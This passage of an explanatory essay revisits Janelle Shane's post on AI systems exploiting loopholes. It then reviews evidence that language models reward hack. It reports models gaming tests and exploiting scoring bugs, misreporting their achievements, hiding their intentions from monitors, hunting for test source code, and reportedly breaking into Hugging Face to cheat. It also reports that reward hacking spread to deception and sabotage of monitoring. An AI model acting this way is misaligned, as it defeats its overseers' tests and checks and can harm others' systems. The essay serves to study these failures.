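| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The two controllers with almost perfect scores in the imitation lasted between five and six seconds in the real game, slightly worse than random play, which scored 210. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller lasted about 31 seconds on average, better than the previous best of 820 steps, though results varied a lot from game to game. At 1.30, the imitation was so difficult that the controller learned less.

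Shane attributes the trick to "a special combination of movements". That matches the early experiments, but at the lowest temperature the controller did not need any special movements. The imitation of the game always produced something close to its most likely prediction, in which no monster fired, so there were no fireballs whatever the controller did.

Scores in the imitation would have been a bad guide to the right temperature, since the controllers that did best there did worst in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber could choose 1.15 only because they could test in the real game. Dharna and colleagues point out that researchers increasingly train programs inside learned imitations like this one, where any mistake effectively becomes a law of physics for the program.

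### Sheep, grass and the limits of a score

In the Doom experiment, gaps in the recordings led to errors in the imitation, which the controller then exploited. Gaps in training data also led the image recogniser to label empty fields as containing sheep, since its training pictures showed sheep and grass together, but no program exploited that error.

Suppose a training set has 500 photographs of sheep in green fields and 500 of streets and kitchens. A system that answers "sheep" whenever it detects a sheep labels all 1,000 correctly, and so does one that answers "sheep" whenever it detects grass. The designer wants to maximise the share of correct labels, but this score doesn't distinguish the two systems. If the designer keeps the same scoring rule but adds 100 photographs of empty green fields, the system that detects sheep still scores 100%, while the one that detects grass falls to 91%.

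More data would not have helped with the sorting program, because an empty list passes the "in order" test for every possible input. The researchers had to change what the test measured. More data could help the sheep detector, which is the practical reason for treating its error as a shortcut learned from data rather than an exploited score. Shane's statement that the system "learned to recognize grass" is a guess at which shortcut it took. The system did not need a sheep, since it also labeled empty fields as having sheep. But it might have been responding to hills or open sky as much as to grass.

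Evolutionary algorithms can find such shortcuts too. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune in which neural networks had to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. The experimenters changed which objects were food in every generation, so that the networks could not inherit the answers. Some networks did very well even though they had almost no connections and ignored most of what they could sense. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by eating every second object. Lehman and colleagues list this among the flawed fitness functions, but the experimenters fixed the problem by randomizing the order of the objects, without changing how they scored the networks.

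## What did the post influence, and has its closing argument held up?

The clearest trace of the post is in Victoria Krakovna's public list of specification gaming examples, which predates the post. Krakovna announced the list in *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2 April 2018), eleven days before Shane's post. It then had 30 entries, most of them from earlier collections, including the Lehman paper.

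### Shane's share of Krakovna's list

A later copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, records who supplied each entry. Four entries are credited to "Lehman et al, 2018 / Janelle Shane": the clapping creatures, the falling towers, the robots that sank into the floor and the pole that flipped over. The credit does not name the post, but the clapping creatures and the pole were not in Shane's earlier Twitter thread, so the post is the likely source for at least those two.

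Several other examples that Shane had retold do not carry her name. The copy credits the twitching swimmer, the aircraft brake and the emptied list to the Lehman paper alone, the deleted answers to the paper and James Koppel, and the Q\*bert bug to Sudhanshu Kasewa. Krakovna was already using the Lehman paper, so the list might well have included the four examples that do carry Shane's name even without her post.

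The list grew quickly. Readers had sent in 20 more examples by the time Krakovna reviewed how people were using it, and Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues put the total at around 60 in *Specification gaming* (2020). Krakovna estimated that the list had taken about ten hours of work, and thought it had spread partly because it was fun to read.

Krakovna used the examples mainly to answer people who, shown only one, tend to say that the designer can simply close the loophole. Each loophole does look obvious afterwards, but Krakovna found that people shown 50 examples could see that closing loopholes one at a time would not scale. This is a good argument against expecting designers to foresee every loophole. It is a weaker argument against fixing loopholes as they are found, because the researchers in many of these stories did that and eventually got what they wanted. This approach works when the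 first failure does little harm, as in a simulation.

Krakovna also used the examples to distinguish two kinds of failure. In reward gaming, the designer has chosen the wrong reward. Krakovna cited a program that, when trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, circled a lagoon hitting the same three targets and never finished the race. In reward tampering, the reward is implemented incorrectly, or the program can affect it. Krakovna classed the Q\*bert bug as reward tampering, but knew of no real case in which a program had taken control of the reward signal itself, probably because programs of the time could do little outside their tasks.

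### Later retellings

Shane kept using the examples. In a post on AI Weirdness (2019), she described a robot-building workshop at that year's TED conference. Each team had about an hour, some craft materials and four weak motors to build something that could reach a finish line across a metre of carpet. Shane's team copied the simulated robots and built a tower meant to fall across the line. It fell an inch short, and a robot that waddled on foam flippers won.

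Shane reused the falling robots in her book later that year, in a chapter on teaching simulated robots to walk. The Physics World review (2020) mentions them along with robots that used faults in simulated physics to teleport. It also describes a more serious case from the book, in which a program trained on a company's past hiring can learn to reject CVs that mention women's colleges. Wikipedia's article on reward hacking cites the book, not the post, for the tic-tac-toe and list-sorting stories.

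Direct references to the post are hard to find outside the MetaFilter thread and the credits in Krakovna's list. Much of the attention went to that list, which Boing Boing recommended as "incredibly fun-to-read", or to the Lehman paper. Even when a later story resembles Shane's version, it may not have come from her post. In *When AIs Start Hacking* (2021), the security expert Bruce Schneier described a simulated creature that grew tall enough to fall across a distant finish line. Sims's towers had no finish line, but both Shane's workshop and Ha's long-legged program did, and Schneier does not name Shane in the essay. The stories were also still changing as people retold them. A reader commenting on the essay remembered the tic-tac-toe program as a Go program that "always won".

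### The argument about cake

Shane ends the post on AI Weirdness with a reason not to worry too much about algorithms killing all humans. That would be "really really hard", she writes, and machine learning will probably find any easier way to solve a problem. If baking a delicious cake is an easier solution, she argues, the algorithm will do that instead. This is partly a joke, and the next lines promise cake to people who support the blog, but it is also an argument that deserves an answer.

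The closing argument's strength is that it does not depend on a benevolent program or a careful designer. Even if the score is badly wrong, the program will tend to settle on whatever earns points with the least searching. In the post's examples, this was usually something trivial, such as falling over or returning an empty list. A catastrophe would require many difficult steps to succeed, and there is almost always an easier way to get a high score.

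Suppose, for illustration, that a harmful plan needs 20 correct steps in a row and a harmless shortcut needs one. A program that gets each step right half the time would complete the plan about once in a million attempts, but would manage the shortcut half the time. An evolutionary algorithm has a further handicap, because a half-finished plan usually earns no extra score and so is copied no more often than its rivals.

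The first weakness is that a task's difficulty depends on who is attempting it and what they have access to. In the same example, if the program gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes the 20-step plan in 36% of attempts. The shortcut is still easier, but the plan is now feasible, and it becomes the best option if somebody has blocked the shortcut.

Krakovna and colleagues made a similar point in 2020, that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit a poorer one would miss. An error in the score can therefore matter more as algorithms improve. Dharna and colleagues describe an example from 2024. Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained a program to play the dungeon game *NetHack*, using a language model's judgement of what looked like progress as part of the reward. The task was to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. The program succeeded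 40% of the time, an unprecedented rate, but without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mould, which made the player's character hallucinate, so nearby monsters kept changing their appearance. Eventually one looked like the Oracle, and the scoring code counted it as the real one. Earlier algorithms had attempted the same task without finding this trick.

An algorithm's ability to exploit a system depends as much on its access to that system as on its skill. Schneier noted in 2021 that most known examples came from simulations, where every rule is in a form a computer can use, and thought that the vagueness of most real systems would protect them for a while. He expected trouble first in systems that are well specified and almost entirely digital, such as finance and tax. Krakovna and colleagues wrote that real systems also have something like simulator bugs. Their example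 is a traffic management program whose designers never considered that the road network's software might have security holes.

Shane's confidence also rested on a low estimate of AI's abilities. In an interview for Science Friday's *For Better Or Weirder* (2019), she compared the computing power of AI systems of the time to an earthworm's and did not expect AI smarter than humans in our lifetimes, "Probably not even close." The earthworm comparison was reasonable for the systems in the post, but it is now badly out of date. Dharna and colleagues point out that AI has since solved some important open mathematical problems autonomously.

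### Harm as a side effect

A second objection, which would apply even if AI had stayed at the level of an earthworm, is that a program can cause harm while pursuing something else. The difficulty of causing harm on purpose is then irrelevant, yet the cake argument is about whether killing people or baking a cake is the easier way to reach a goal.

The post contains an example of this. The program that controlled the aircraft brake scored perfectly with a force that, as Shane says, would have killed the pilot. It had no obstacle to overcome, because the overflow kept the force from counting in the score, so killing the pilot carried no penalty.

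Dharna and colleagues describe a similar case with a real machine, a fusion reactor in Lausanne. A reinforcement learning program, published in 2022, controlled the reactor's magnetic coils and held the plasma stable for two seconds, which had seemed impossible to some of the physicists. But it did so with coils intended for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the reactor. The program's score rewarded a stable plasma, and nobody had thought to include damage to the reactor. The physicists asked the team not to use the method again because they feared that it would eventually break the machine. The team then took those coils out of the program's control and retrained it successfully.

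Shane accepted much of this in her Science Friday interview. When asked about the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian because its software did not allow for people outside crossings, she blamed the instruction and the system's lack of common sense. Her main worry was that people would trust simple systems too much. That worry is compatible with the cake argument if the argument covers only deliberate extermination, but then the argument gives little reassurance about other harms.

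The pilot and reactor examples don't show that killing everyone would be easy. A side effect can reach only as far as the system that causes it, so one brake can endanger only one aircraft. The objection therefore becomes more serious as people connect programs to more things.

### When a model can work out how it is scored

An evolutionary algorithm finds exploits by chance, as in the example of the deleted answers, but a language model can read the scoring code, work out what would score well, and try that first.

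FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, falls somewhere in between. A language model rewrites programs, and the system uses an automatic score to select which ones to keep. Alex Novikov, who worked on it, told Dharna and colleagues that FunSearch had found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make it easier to match. This is much closer to tampering with the reward than the Q\*bert bug. But FunSearch's language models were simple by later standards, and Novikov attributed the system's creativity on a mathematical problem to gradual improvement by trial and error. The exploit is therefore weak evidence that the model understood what it was doing.

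The evidence of understanding is stronger for later models. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI testing organisation METR, describes models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task set-up. When asked, the same models disavowed such strategies and showed that they knew users would not want them. Sims's towers had no such knowledge, but if a model knows what the user wants and still cheats, explaining the task better may not help.

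METR tested this by changing the instructions. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the results in a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI. The model cheated in 80% of runs with the original instructions, 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, 70% with "Please do not reward hack", and 95% when asked to use methods that the designer had probably intended. All the figures are multiples of 5%, so there may have been only about 20 runs for each wording, and the rise from 80% to 95% would then be a difference of three runs. It is safer to conclude that none of the wordings came close to stopping the cheating.

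Many of these models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives researchers evidence they never had with evolved programs. Rogero quotes notes from OpenAI models in training, including a proposal to "circumvent verify to always return true". In another study, by Kunvar Thaman, models gave an explicit rationale in 72% of reward hacking episodes, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. But this evidence can become unreliable if developers include a monitor of the written reasoning in the training signal, because models can learn to hide their intentions and keep cheating.

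Blocking the exploits is not always enough either. According to Rogero, models that cannot find leaked answers on the web may look for the test's source code, and if they lose access to that, they may look for workarounds or other copies. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given. METR published an investigation in August.

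The premise of the cake argument has held up very well, since models often do take an easier route when they find one. But the hope that the easiest route would reliably be harmless has failed, because that route has sometimes been an attack on somebody else's computers. Most of the cheating has still been less harmful, such as copying a known answer, and nothing in this evidence suggests that exterminating humanity has become an easy way to pass a test.

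Learning even a harmless shortcut may have harmful side effects. Rogero reports that in a 2025 Anthropic experiment, models that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Telling the model during training that the hacks were acceptable reduced this effect, but it did not remove the loopholes, and later work found gaps in the method.

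### How often it happens

The anecdotes behind the post were hand-picked, so they don't show how often such surprises occur. Lehman and colleagues argued that the diversity of their anecdotes showed "how common and widespread" surprises were, but diversity is evidence only that they were widespread. The 26 stories in the 2026 sequel by Dharna and colleagues have the same limitation, and so does Krakovna's list, because nobody submits the runs in which nothing odd happened.

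Newer studies measure how often models cheat, counting ordinary runs as well. Rogero cites a METR finding from early 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, a set of programming tasks. The software company Cursor had an AI auditor examine 731 attempts by a later model, Claude Opus 4.8 Max, at another programming test. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful solutions, the model had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. In records of people's real coding sessions, the research group Transluce found high rates of cheating, such as overstating what the model had achieved, but classed just under 2% as severe.

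These percentages measure different things, so they should not be averaged or read as a trend. METR counted attempts, Cursor counted only successes, and Transluce looked at everyday work instead of tests. Task difficulty also matters. Thaman found that models could behave well on standard tasks but start cheating on harder versions.

It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more often. Cursor found that they generally do, except among OpenAI's GPT models. A test called ImpossibleBench found the same general pattern, except among Anthropic's Claude models, while another test, SpecBench, found less reward hacking in more capable models. The results may differ because greater ability makes exploits easier to find but also makes the real task easier to do, so a model has less need to cheat.
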